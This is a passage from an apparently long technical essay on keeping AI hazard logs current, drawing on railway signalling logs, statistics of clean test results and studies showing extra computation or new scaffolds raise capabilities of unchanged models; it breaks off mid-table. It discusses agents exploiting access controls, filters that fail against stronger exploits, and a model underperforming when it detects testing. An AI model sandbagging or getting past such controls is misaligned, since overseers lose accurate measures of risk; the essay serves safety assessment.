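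In one worked example, a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor must respond within five seconds. Engineers discover a flaw in the tool they used to calculate the worst-case response time. They mark the tool's results as doubtful, then every claim that rests on those results, up to the claim that the computer responds within five seconds. Separate tests also support that claim, with response times well under five seconds. The engineers could accept the weaker argument for a while, but it is probably better to repeat the calculation with a corrected tool. The computer never changed, so the method also works when only the evidence is in doubt.

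A hazard log can use the same method if the team stores it as a graph, with a node for each item and a link wherever one item depends on another. The procedure is then:

1. Mark the item that has changed or come into doubt.
2. Follow its links to every piece of evidence that depends on it, directly or through other items, and mark that evidence as suspect.
3. Flag every entry that the suspect evidence supports.
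4. Have an engineer examine each flag, decide what to do and record the reason.

*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that does similar work on safety cases. It uses the old system, the new system and the links to mark each part of the safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". The engineer could also use these labels for the decisions in step 4.

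A small graph for H-017 might look like this, leaving out the requirements between the tests and the entry:

| Node | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Account permissions | Nothing else in this graph |
| Scaffold release 2.3 | Nothing else in this graph |
| Model version 4.1 | Nothing else in this graph |
| T-07: the database refuses the agent's account | Account permissions |
| T-08: the approval step stops commands that change data | Scaffold |
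| E-12: the agent does not exploit the access controls in ten attempts per task | Scaffold, model |
| H-017 | T-07, T-08, E-12 |

Suppose the tools team installs scaffold release 2.4. The administrator marks the scaffold, follows its links to T-08 and E-12, and flags H-017. T-07 is unaffected. If release 2.4 only changes how the agent displays its progress, an engineer can mark both suspect items "reuse". But if it lets the agent make fifty attempts, E-12 needs rechecking because the testers allowed only ten.

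Kelly and McDermid recommend that engineers record their reason even when they decide that a change has no effect, because a wrong decision can hide the change's consequences. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) proposes that developers also record why they changed the design or code, so that safety analysts can judge the effect.

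A change of context has wider effects. Under Kelly and McDermid's rules, it casts doubt on the claim made in that context and on everything beneath it in the argument. If the company moved the agent from order-processing software to payroll, all three pieces of evidence would be suspect, even if the model, scaffold and permissions stayed the same.

The procedure is designed to flag too much, and the engineer dismisses the false alarms. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 publications from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date. Most could flag parts that a change had not affected, and engineers in industry were still doing the work by hand. In the review's comparison, none of the 26 automatically detected the effects of newly added test evidence or a changed operating environment. An AI team needs to detect both kinds of effect,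 because people may discover new abilities in an unchanged model or connect it to new tools.

A missing link is harder to notice than a false alarm because nothing alerts an engineer to it. Links also go out of date as the items they connect change. A team can reduce the problem by having its test software record the build state on every run, but people still have to identify less obvious dependencies, such as the assumption that engineers read commands before approving them.

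### When the weights change

If the developer replaces model version 4.1 with 4.2, E-12 becomes suspect because the graph links it directly to the model. T-08 should be suspect too, although the team drew no such link, because the testers checked the approval step using the kinds of command that version 4.1 tended to write. If version 4.2 puts more of its changes inside scripts, more of them may get past the approval step. T-07 is still valid, because the database refuses the agent's account whichever model is using it. But T-07 covers only an ordinary connection, not whether version 4.2 is better at finding passwords or exploiting flaws.

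The procedure will flag almost every entry in the log, because almost every entry for an AI agent will rest partly on tests of the agent's behaviour. That warning is reasonable, but it does little to help the team decide where to start.

With conventional software, engineers can shorten the list by comparing the old and new code. Comparing two sets of weights may show billions of altered numbers that no known method can match to requirements. Even the developer may struggle to explain the result. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update might have become too flattering because several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly.

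Railway engineers have a similar problem with configuration data, such as the track layout loaded into signalling software. Abbott Risk Consulting notes that errors in some data items can have unpredictable results, and that it may be simplest to treat such errors as potential causes of every hazard. An AI team could reasonably treat a change of weights the same way.

Kelly and McDermid suggest using independent evidence and safety margins to make an argument withstand change. A margin helps with some changes to an AI service. For example, if testers allow a hundred attempts and the service allows ten, a modest increase in the service's limit need not invalidate the result. The margin is much less reassuring after the weights change, because the testers measured it on the old model. Independent evidence then helps only if some of it does not depend on the weights.

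The team can use that distinction to decide which entries to examine first, but not how much to retest. H-017 still has T-07 to support one of its controls. An entry about the agent giving engineers misleading summaries of its work might be supported only by behavioural tests of version 4.1, so the team should examine it sooner.

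## What it takes to close an entry, and what closure claims

Once a team can trace an entry to its evidence, someone has to decide whether that evidence is enough to close the entry. If the log contains only the word "closed", later readers cannot tell which version and uses the decision covers.

### Open, cancelled, resolved and closed

Abbott Risk Consulting lists four statuses that a project will typically need:

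| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open | The team has not agreed on the action that would close the hazard |
| Cancelled | The team has decided that the event is not a hazard, or that another hazard wholly contains it |
| Resolved | The team has agreed on the action but not completed it |
| Closed | The team has completed the action |

Every open or resolved hazard needs an action that will move it towards closure, and the person responsible has to know about the action and accept it.

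"Resolved" sounds more final than it is. Entry H-017 would have counted as resolved on the day the administrator created it, because the company had already agreed what to do, even though the agent could still read files containing the production passwords. Abbott Risk Consulting also suggests "conditionally closed" for a hazard whose agreed actions are not all in place. That label is even riskier, because a hurried reader may notice only the word "closed".

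Even "closed" means only that the action is complete, and a team could finish every action on its list and still be left with too much risk. The Ministry of Defence's SMP11 procedure addresses this by requiring the log to contain, for each hazard, either a recommendation for further action or a formal record of its acceptance with the ALARP justification. An entry with its actions complete and the hazard's acceptance documented is closed in the same sense as the railway junction entry.

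The ministry wants a hazard to stay open, and its ALARP argument to stay provisional, until someone confirms that all the actions are satisfactorily complete. It gives the example of a control that depends on an operating procedure, which might not be written until long after engineers first identify the hazard. In the meantime, nobody should declare the equipment operational or use it anywhere it might present a hazard, including in trials. In cases of military need, the ministry may declare a risk ALARP with measures outstanding, but only under strict guidelines.

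The mention of trials matters for AI because companies often begin with a pilot for a few staff or customers. A pilot on a live network counts as use, so under the ministry's rule the company in the invented example would have to keep its agent away from the exposed passwords from the day the company opened H-017, however few engineers were using the agent.

### The grounds for closing an entry

Teams close entries for different reasons, and a different discovery would prove each one wrong. One hazard in the *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) illustrates three of these reasons. The log covers the European Train Control System (ETCS) and was written by UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers that includes Alstom, Siemens and Thales.

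Entry H0041 concerns a train reversing on instructions it receives by radio. Under baseline 2, an older set of specifications, the reversing train rejects the trackside computer's acknowledgement of the train's data. The computer then cannot send the train new instructions, such as permission to reverse further.

The baseline 3 specification removes the hazard by requiring the train to accept the acknowledgement. Railways with baseline 2 equipment have to manage it in other ways. The problem can arise when a train loses radio contact and then receives a command to start a new session from a balise, a transponder fixed to the track. UNISIG suggests controlling this by not sending that command from balises in places where trains may reverse. The problem can also arise when other equipment on the train changes the data. UNISIG proposes no control for this case and asks each project to show that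 the remaining risk is acceptable.

A team may also close an entry because it judges the hazard not credible, meaning nobody can describe a believable way for it to happen. This is a stronger claim than "unlikely". In H0001, a train can overrun the point it must not pass only if several things go wrong together, including the driver ignoring the limit and a larger than expected error in the train's estimated position. UNISIG comments that the combined probability might be low enough, but still tells trackside engineers to do their utmost to avoid the hazard. The sequence is improbable but believable, so the honest course is to reduce the risk and then accept what is left.

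| Ground | What the team claims | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The system can no longer get into the hazardous state | Someone finds another route into that state, or restores the function that caused it |
| Controlled | Named controls keep the risk low enough | A control fails, someone bypasses or removes it, or people do not behave as the team assumed |
| Accepted | The remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP | The risk turns out to be higher than the estimate, or a further control becomes cheap |
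| Not credible | No believable sequence of events leads to the hazard | One demonstration, even in a laboratory and even if it harms nobody |

The ministry's "out of scope" label belongs in the same group. It is a claim about where the system's boundary lies and how people use the system, so one user doing something the team had excluded is enough to disprove it.

Most entries will rest on more than one ground. Controls rarely eliminate a risk, so someone has to accept the remaining risk. An entry with four causes may also need a separate ground for each. If the log gives only the overall status, an engineer who gets a surprising test result has to reconstruct the original reasoning before deciding whether the result matters.

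### Closure by version in the train control log

UNISIG learns of hazards mainly from projects that are installing the system. It logs a hazard only if other projects might not easily identify it and the risk is high enough to need a control. UNISIG does not claim that the log is exhaustive, and each project remains responsible for assessing its own risks and judging whether any remaining risk is acceptable.

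Issue 1.5.0 of the log, dated 10 May 2022, appears to be the latest. The *CCS TSI Application Guide*, a list of specifications from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives "ERA website" in place of the log's version number. The link in ERA's *Important Information*, a notice from December 2024, still led to issue 1.5.0. Citing the website directs projects to the current log, but a project that relies on a closure should record which issue it read.

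Each entry has a number, a headline, a description, a proposed mitigation and the party that should carry it out. UNISIG also sorts hazards into two categories. Category 1 hazards come from shortcomings in the specification, and the log links each one to the formal change request that addresses it. Category 2 hazards come from fitting ETCS into a working railway, and projects control them with engineering or operating rules. A change to the specification can close a Category 1 hazard for everyone who adopts it, but most Category 2 hazards remain relevant in every version.

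The log is a useful model because of its last field, "Relevant in ETCS baseline". This is a small table with the version of the trackside equipment down one side and, usually, the version of the equipment on the train along the top. Each combination is marked "Y" if the hazard is relevant to it and "N" if not. The log covers baseline 2 and two releases of baseline 3. Baseline 3 trackside equipment can use either of two message versions, only one of which is compatible with baseline 2 trains, so there are five trackside configurations.

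In October 2009, UNISIG added two rows to each entry, one for the baseline in which the hazard was found and one for the baseline that solved it. In April 2012, it replaced both with the "relevant in" field. Entry H0037 shows why "solved in baseline 3" was not enough.

That entry concerns radio block centres, the trackside computers that signal to trains by radio how far they may go. As a train approaches the boundary between two centres, the centre handing it over sends the train's details to the centre accepting it. In baseline 2, the first centre can send those details only in its opening message. If they change during the handover, it has no clear way to send the new ones without cancelling the whole procedure, and the accepting centre may keep using the wrong details.

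UNISIG describes three workarounds. The first centre can cancel the handover whenever safety-related details change, which may make trains brake unnecessarily. It can cancel only when certain details change, such as axle load, but then the accepting centre doesn't receive changes to the train's length or maximum speed. Or it can never cancel, in which case the accepting centre doesn't receive any changes. The right choice depends on the location. Baseline 3 properly solves the problem by adding a message that carries the changed details.

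UNISIG added H0037 in May 2010 and recorded it as closed for baseline 3 in January 2011. But the new message helps only if both centres can use it. With five configurations on each side of the boundary, there are 25 pairings:

| | Accepting centre: baseline 2 | Accepting centre: baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Handing over: baseline 2** | Relevant (1 pairing) | Relevant (4 pairings) |
| **Handing over: baseline 3** | Relevant (4 pairings) | Not relevant (16 pairings) |

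The 2022 log therefore shows the hazard as closed in 16 pairings and still relevant in 9. A railway that had upgraded all its centres, and remembered only that H0037 was "closed for baseline 3", could overlook that a neighbouring railway had not upgraded its own.

### When the newer version brings the hazard

The old equipment causes the trouble in H0037, but in H0057 a baseline 3 train can be at risk because it behaves as its specification requires. A train may receive a country's operating settings before it reaches the place where they apply. If it loses power in between, a baseline 3 train deletes the stored settings. Baseline 2 trackside equipment may not expect this and may not send them again, so the train falls back on default settings that could be less restrictive. Deleting or keeping the settings is safe only if the trackside equipment expects it, so an older train can also be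 at risk when it keeps settings that newer trackside equipment assumes it has deleted.

Another change closed one entry and led to a new one. According to UNISIG, change request 782 addressed H0018, which is now relevant only to baseline 2. The same change introduced a new way for trains to recalculate their position, and H0061 covers cases in which the recalculation could make the start of a speed restriction seem farther away than it is.

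H0043 exists only because baseline 3 added a function that lets a train ignore chosen balises, which is useful while a line is under construction. The hazard is that the train might read a balise it should ignore during the work, or keep ignoring one after the line has opened. The row for baseline 2 trackside equipment reads "N" throughout, while the row for baseline 3 equipment using the compatible messages reads "Y" for every train, including baseline 2 trains. UNISIG asks railways to take particular care to keep baseline 2 trains out.

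An AI agent also has parts that people update separately. Suppose model version 4.1 asks for confirmation before it deletes anything, but the developer removes this behavior from version 4.2 because the newest scaffold asks instead. The hazard is closed for the new model in the new scaffold, and for the old model in either scaffold. It is open for a customer who installs the new model in last year's scaffold, because neither asks for confirmation. Marking the entry "closed for version 4.2" would therefore be as misleading as marking it "closed for baseline 3".

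A version number may also be too coarse to define what a closure covers. In H0060, UNISIG marks baseline 2 trains as affected by an ambiguity about messages they have rejected, except those whose software already behaves as the later correction requires. The closure depends on the software each train runs, so an AI team should attach closures to a build state, not a product name.

UNISIG uses a third mark, "n/a", mostly for baseline 2 trains on track that sends the incompatible messages. It did not analyse that combination, so the mark does not mean the combination is safe. Such a train can technically still run there in certain modes without the system stopping it, and UNISIG wrote H0076 to deal with this. AI teams need a similar mark for combinations that nobody has tested, and they should expect someone to try those combinations anyway.

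The log has no column for baseline 4. The 2023 regulation that introduced it, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes one new system version as fully backwards compatible and another as not compatible. Even for the compatible version, a project cannot simply copy the "N" from baseline 3. Compatibility means that old and new equipment can work together, but the hazard may still be present when they do. As in H0057, an old and a new version can communicate perfectly well while making different assumptions.

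### Entries that disappear

The UNISIG log records closure by version carefully, but it is a poor model for dismissing hazards because it keeps the hazard's number and empties the entry. The 2022 log contains dozens of pages with only a number and the words "Intentionally left empty. No action by application projects is required." Under the Ministry of Defence's rule against deletion, a dismissed hazard stays in the log with the reasons for dismissing it.

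UNISIG leaves an entry empty either because the hazard is not complete or because it is not relevant to any baseline. The log uses the same words in both cases, so a reader cannot tell whether the work is unfinished or the hazard can be ignored. H0008 used to include a sentence explaining that the hazard had not been considered relevant, but an editor removed it in March 2021. H0036 went into the log in March 2010, and UNISIG closed it two years later because a change request was rejected. A reader today cannot find out from the log what the hazard was or whether the reasoning for closing it still holds.

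UNISIG deleted eight of the missing entries, H0053 to H0060, on 16 October 2014 because it had not yet fully agreed them with ERA, and it had restored them all by June 2015. They included H0055, about a train that could keep moving backwards after exceeding its permitted distance, which could cause a derailment or collision. Disagreement about an entry is a reason to leave it open, because the disagreement is not evidence about the hazard.

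UNISIG added H0045 as a blank entry on 2 April 2012, deleted it 17 days later and added it again in October. It now covers the risk that a driver leaves a shunting area without the system stopping the train. Because the original entry was blank, nobody can tell from the log whether this is the same hazard. UNISIG also removed H0075 shortly before the February 2018 release because meetings about it had not reached a conclusion. By 2022 it was back as a full entry, relevant to every baseline, but the change history doesn't record its return.

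UNISIG has some reason to withhold half-analysed hazards, since it publishes the log for projects to act on and these hazards might waste their time or mislead them. It now labels several unfinished entries "Under Analysis", which is much clearer than a blank page. An AI team could use the same label in reports it sends to others while keeping the full text in its own log.

### "The model cannot do this" and "the safeguards stop it"

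Suppose an AI team has an entry about an agent that exploits a flaw in a database's access controls. The team might close the entry as not credible because the model cannot write a working exploit. Or it might close the entry by control because a filter blocks exploits and the agent's account has few permissions. Both reasons may be true, but they rest on different evidence.

Engineers usually have a physical reason for calling a hazard not credible. They can rule out a tsunami in Berlin, for example, because the city is too far from the sea. An AI team instead has a record of failed attempts to get the model to do a task. These may show that the task is beyond the model, or only that the testers did not find the right approach. A single success by the team, a customer or a researcher with a different scaffold would show that the model can do it.

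An entry closed by a control can stay closed even after the model is found to have a new ability. The limit on the agent's account, for example, still holds unless it has a flaw the agent can now exploit. A filter is less dependable. If its designers tested it only on the clumsy exploits that the current model writes, they have little evidence about how it would handle good ones.

A team that relies first on its belief that the model cannot write exploits has little reason to test the filter properly. If the belief is false, the team loses its ground for closure and has no evidence for another. It can avoid this by testing the safeguards as though the model already had the ability. A security specialist can write a working exploit and pass it through the filter, or testers can give the agent a production password and see what the other controls do.

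Other common claims fit the same scheme. Training a model to refuse a request is a control, because the ability may still be available to someone who gets around the refusal. Taking away a tool removes the hazard only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. "Our customers do not use it for that" is a claim about scope, and a weak one for a general-purpose model, because customers decide what to use it for.

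### What a clean test result can support

If "cannot" rests on failed attempts, the team needs to know how much a given number of failures can show. The calculation for the 300 password tests extends to any number of trials. Suppose the agent succeeds at something harmful in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

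(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three: after n clean trials, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular model is safe. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean.

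| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Events this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

A result of 0 events in 300 trials is compatible with a rate of 10,000 events in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or the model may be incapable of the behavior, but these trials cannot show either. Few teams could run the three million trials needed to lower the upper limit on the rate to one event in a million. For a widely used model, the statistics alone will therefore seldom justify closing a serious hazard as not credible.

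One success in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the success rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%, so an estimate of the risk might hardly change. But it disproves the claim that the model cannot do the task. A team that had closed the entry as not credible would therefore have to reopen it, while a team that had closed it as accepted, at a rate of up to 2%, could leave it closed.

The rule also depends on the trials being independent. Testers might reach 300 trials by running the agent ten times on each of 30 tasks. If an agent that fails a task once nearly always fails it again, the testers have learned little more than they would from 30 trials, and the limit is closer to 10%.

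The limit also does not apply to conditions that the testers did not try. Suppose they set 300 different tasks, allowed ten attempts at each, and all 3,000 attempts failed. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule puts the success rate per attempt below about 0.1%. A service that allows a hundred attempts per task could then succeed on up to about 9.5% of tasks, because 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095. This limit is almost ten times as high as the one for ten attempts, based on the same test results.

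Attackers are a worse problem because they do not pick inputs at random. An agent might misbehave on only one input in a million, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. For deliberate attacks, the team should rely on controls and on people who try hard to break them, and treat the average failure rate as background information.

### Closure conditions

The train control log makes closure depend on two things, the version on the train and the version beside the track. For an AI system, a closure needs at least four conditions, which can be written as the arguments of a formula:

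**Closed(v, U, e, d)**

Closing an entry claims that, as of date d, the agreed actions for version v are complete and someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk, for uses U, on the basis of elicitation effort e. The claim is incomplete if the date, version, uses or elicitation effort is missing, just as "closed" was incomplete for H0037 until UNISIG added the pairings. These closure conditions are unrelated to the status "conditionally closed", which means that work is outstanding.

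The version is the complete build state, so a different build state needs its own closure.

The uses include the tasks, the users and what the agent can reach. A closure for a broad set of uses also covers every narrower one if the team has removed the hazard, but not if it has only measured an average. Suppose 15 of the 300 clean trials involved refunds. For refunds alone, the rule applies to only those 15 trials, and a success rate of about 18% would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. If the company then gives the agent a job handling only refunds, the 1% limit does not apply.

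Elicitation effort can't be measured on a single scale. A hundred attempts without tools is not clearly more or less effort than ten attempts with a debugger, and neither reveals what fine-tuning might bring out. The team should therefore record the number of tasks and attempts, the tools and computation used, the time skilled people spent on prompts, and whether the safeguards were on. This is the one condition with no counterpart in the train control log, because a train's designers specify what it does and there is no need to record how hard anyone tried to make it do more.

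The date matters even if the system doesn't change, because a later reader can use it to work out which elicitation methods people knew about and what further controls would have cost at the time.

If every entry stated four conditions, much of the text would be the same and people may stop reading it. A log can reduce the repetition by storing each build state and each evaluation record once and referring to it by number, as H-017 already does. Readers can then easily see the conditions that differ between entries, which are the ones worth reading.

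By July 2026, the company in the invented example has completed the actions for H-017. The database team has removed and replaced the exposed passwords and successfully restored a backup. The tools team has confirmed that the approval step catches changes made by the kinds of script that version 4.1 writes. These controls, together with the limits on the agent's own account, are the basis for closing causes (a) to (c). The administrator instead marks cause (d), exploiting a flaw in the database's access controls, as "not considered credible" because the agent never managed it in the 300 tasks of evaluation E-12.

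Given that result, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. In each of those tasks, the testers gave the agent work it could not finish with its own access, and the company expects such work to come up about once a day in normal use. The agent might therefore exploit a flaw as often as once every 100 days. The operations director accepts the remaining risk only after the database team adds a daily check on the number of orders, so that somebody should notice a loss well before the last good backup expires.

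| Condition | Entry H-017 |
|---|---|
| Version (v) | Build state B-09, with model version 4.1 and scaffold release 2.3 |
| Uses (U) | The company's engineers fix and extend the order-processing software, and the agent has access only to the test database |
| Elicitation effort (e) | E-12: 300 different tasks, ten attempts at each, standard scaffold, no fine-tuning |
| Date (d) | 24 July 2026 |
| Status | Closed. Causes (a) to (c): controlled. Cause (d): not considered credible under these conditions. The operations director has accepted the remaining risk. |

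## Reopening entries when an unchanged model turns out to do more

In July, the company marked one cause in entry H-017 "not considered credible" because its agent had never exploited a flaw in the database's access controls during testing. That justification can stop holding even if the model doesn't change, because any better way of using the model could turn a failure in evaluation E-12 into a success.

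### How fixed weights give better results

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model, which they called "post-training enhancements". The cheapest is a better prompt. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an example involving AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of AES, and a researcher asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks against them. At first the model would not engage with the problem, claiming that improvement was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a good deal of prompting. After a few more messages and about a week of work, the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A team that stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure, based mainly on the model's own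 claim that the task was impossible.

Tools help because a model can use them to check its work. For example, a model with access to a test machine can run an exploit it has written, read any error messages and correct its mistakes, while a model without one cannot check whether the exploit works.

More computation lets a single attempt run longer. Testers usually measure this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so on long tasks the scaffold may replace earlier work with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

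Other people may also fine-tune the model if they have the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. This changes their copy but not the original, so the developer's change log may not show it.

Repeating an attempt takes only money and patience. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), and 95% after three hundred.

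Real attempts are seldom fully independent. Suppose a model cannot solve half the tasks in a test and succeeds on 2% of attempts at the others. Its average success rate is still 1%, but with a hundred attempts at each task it would solve only about 43% of them, and it would never solve more than half however many attempts it made.

Someone also has to recognise a success, which is easier for an exploit than for a mathematical argument. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The one that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

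### Re-tests of the same model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how extra computation affects test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. All the models used the same simple scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The researchers ran each model on every task ten times, and in five of those runs they told it whether each answer was right.

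They then compared each model's score at the largest budget testers typically allow with its score at a larger budget, keeping the weights unchanged.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
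| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On the fifth benchmark, a set of medical conversations, the models gained almost nothing. The two large averages are rough, because the spread around each was nearly as big as the average and the FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks. The gains on software were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that performance on the same two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A team that tested a coding agent with a small token budget could therefore have substantially underestimated what it can do.

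Models also improved more with feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained 15.5 points when the researchers told them whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. An agent trying to get past an access control gets this feedback automatically, because the database either grants or denies access.

Models can do much better on security tasks when given more tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. One recent model's horizon on security tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. *Measuring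 AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on simulated attacks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to achieve these gains.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. In December 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. With the team's own scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%, below the 51% of an older model, Opus 4.1. About a week after the team published that score, an outside researcher reported that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The team checked and got 78%. Later corrections to the grading, unrelated to the scaffold, raised this to 95%. Opus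 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the old scaffold.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such jump. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes one action at a time and reads the result. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat GPT-5 in another of METR's scaffolds in only 14.5% of samples. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

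Both comparisons involved Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, but the score nearly doubled in one and stayed the same in the other. The comparisons used different tasks, and Claude Code replaced a different scaffold in each. A safety team therefore has to test a new scaffold on its own tasks, rather than rely on someone else's result, to decide whether the scaffold matters for its own hazard.

### The attack on HAWK

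On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack the model had found on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. The US standards institute, NIST, was considering HAWK for use in a world with quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years.

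The researcher who ran the search had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published papers, while the researcher mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. A test with a single copy might have ended when that copy dismissed the idea. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

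In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) calculate that the attack cuts the work needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which is still far too many to carry out. For the smaller HAWK-256, their program recovered a key in a few hours on one server. No production system used HAWK, and NIST now lists it as withdrawn by its designers.

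It is less clear whether the model was unchanged. Anthropic's post calls it Claude Mythos Preview but does not identify the weights or give the date of the search, except that HAWK's designers received the attack in June. At least two versions had that name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version, which some published tests used, from the much stronger one that went to the Glasswing organisations. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The simplest reading is that Anthropic's researchers used the version the company released in April, but only a build state could show whether they did.

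Anthropic also hasn't reported a failed attempt to break HAWK with the same weights in April. Unlike AISI's comparisons, the case therefore doesn't measure a gain from better elicitation. If the weights were the same, it shows that an important ability went unnoticed for up to 12 weeks after release because nobody had looked for it in the right way.

Suppose Anthropic had opened a log entry in April for the hazard that the model gives an attacker a way to break cryptography. Carlini and colleagues had already reported weaknesses in popular cryptography libraries, all caused by mistakes in how programmers had implemented the algorithms. The entry could have listed such mistakes as a demonstrated cause. On that evidence, it should have marked flaws in the algorithms themselves as "not tested". A mark of "not considered credible" would have been wrong by June, even though experts had studied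 many of these algorithms for years.

The entry could also have recorded how much effort people had put into testing the model. In April, the standard method was to give one agent a short prompt and one file to work on. The HAWK search cost more than 2,000 times as much as the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, and more than five times as much as all thousand OpenBSD runs combined. In the model's system card, its public safety report, Anthropic described outside testers' security results as a lower bound because performance was still rising at the token limit. Readers would then have known that a bigger effort might find more, though not what.

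A team should reopen an entry as soon as a finding calls it into question, without waiting for the finding to be confirmed. Anthropic reports that the AES attack took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to check. If the team kept the entry closed for that month, it would be relying on grounds for closure that it already had reason to doubt. It can close the entry again if the finding turns out to be wrong.

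### Margins, schedules and triggers

One way to prepare is to leave a margin between what the model did in testing and the level at which the hazard becomes serious. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with 2 million tokens, and the team considers 20% dangerous. A margin of 15 points sounds comfortable. But AISI found that success on its security tasks rises by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubles, and suggests that a model at 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The calculation is:

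Number of doublings from 2 million to 50 million = log₂(50 / 2) ≈ 4.6

Gain per doubling = 25 / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

Doublings needed to gain 15 points = 15 / 5.4 ≈ 2.8

Budget at the danger level = 2 million × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens

At AISI, even runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The team would get a better warning if it stated the margin as a budget and wrote that the model may become dangerous with about seven times the computation the testers allowed.

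A margin is easy to calculate but hard to keep, because the team has to add controls or turn down uses while the model still looks safe. It also gives no protection against a jump like the one on CORE-Bench, which no curve drawn with the old scaffold would have predicted. A margin also needs a score that can rise gradually, and E-12 recorded no successes, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The testers could instead count how many steps towards an exploit the agent completes, as AISI does in a simulated network attack with 32 steps.

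A margin can also cover a period of time. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it aggressively extrapolated its time-horizon measurements six months ahead and judged that further development would still pose a low risk if trends held. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, and it relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation.

Scheduled re-testing may catch changes that nobody announces. Repeating E-12 in full, with ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, would cost $30,000 at $10 a run, or $120,000 a year if the company did it every quarter. One long attempt per task would cost a tenth as much. With quarterly tests, a method that appears at a random time will go untested for six weeks on average and up to three months.

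Re-testing achieves little if the testers use last year's scaffold and limits, so someone must first find out which methods now work best. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as it gets more computation. Even a well-designed test can mislead, because a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested.

The team can also re-test in response to particular events, called triggers:

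| Trigger | Why it matters | What it misses |
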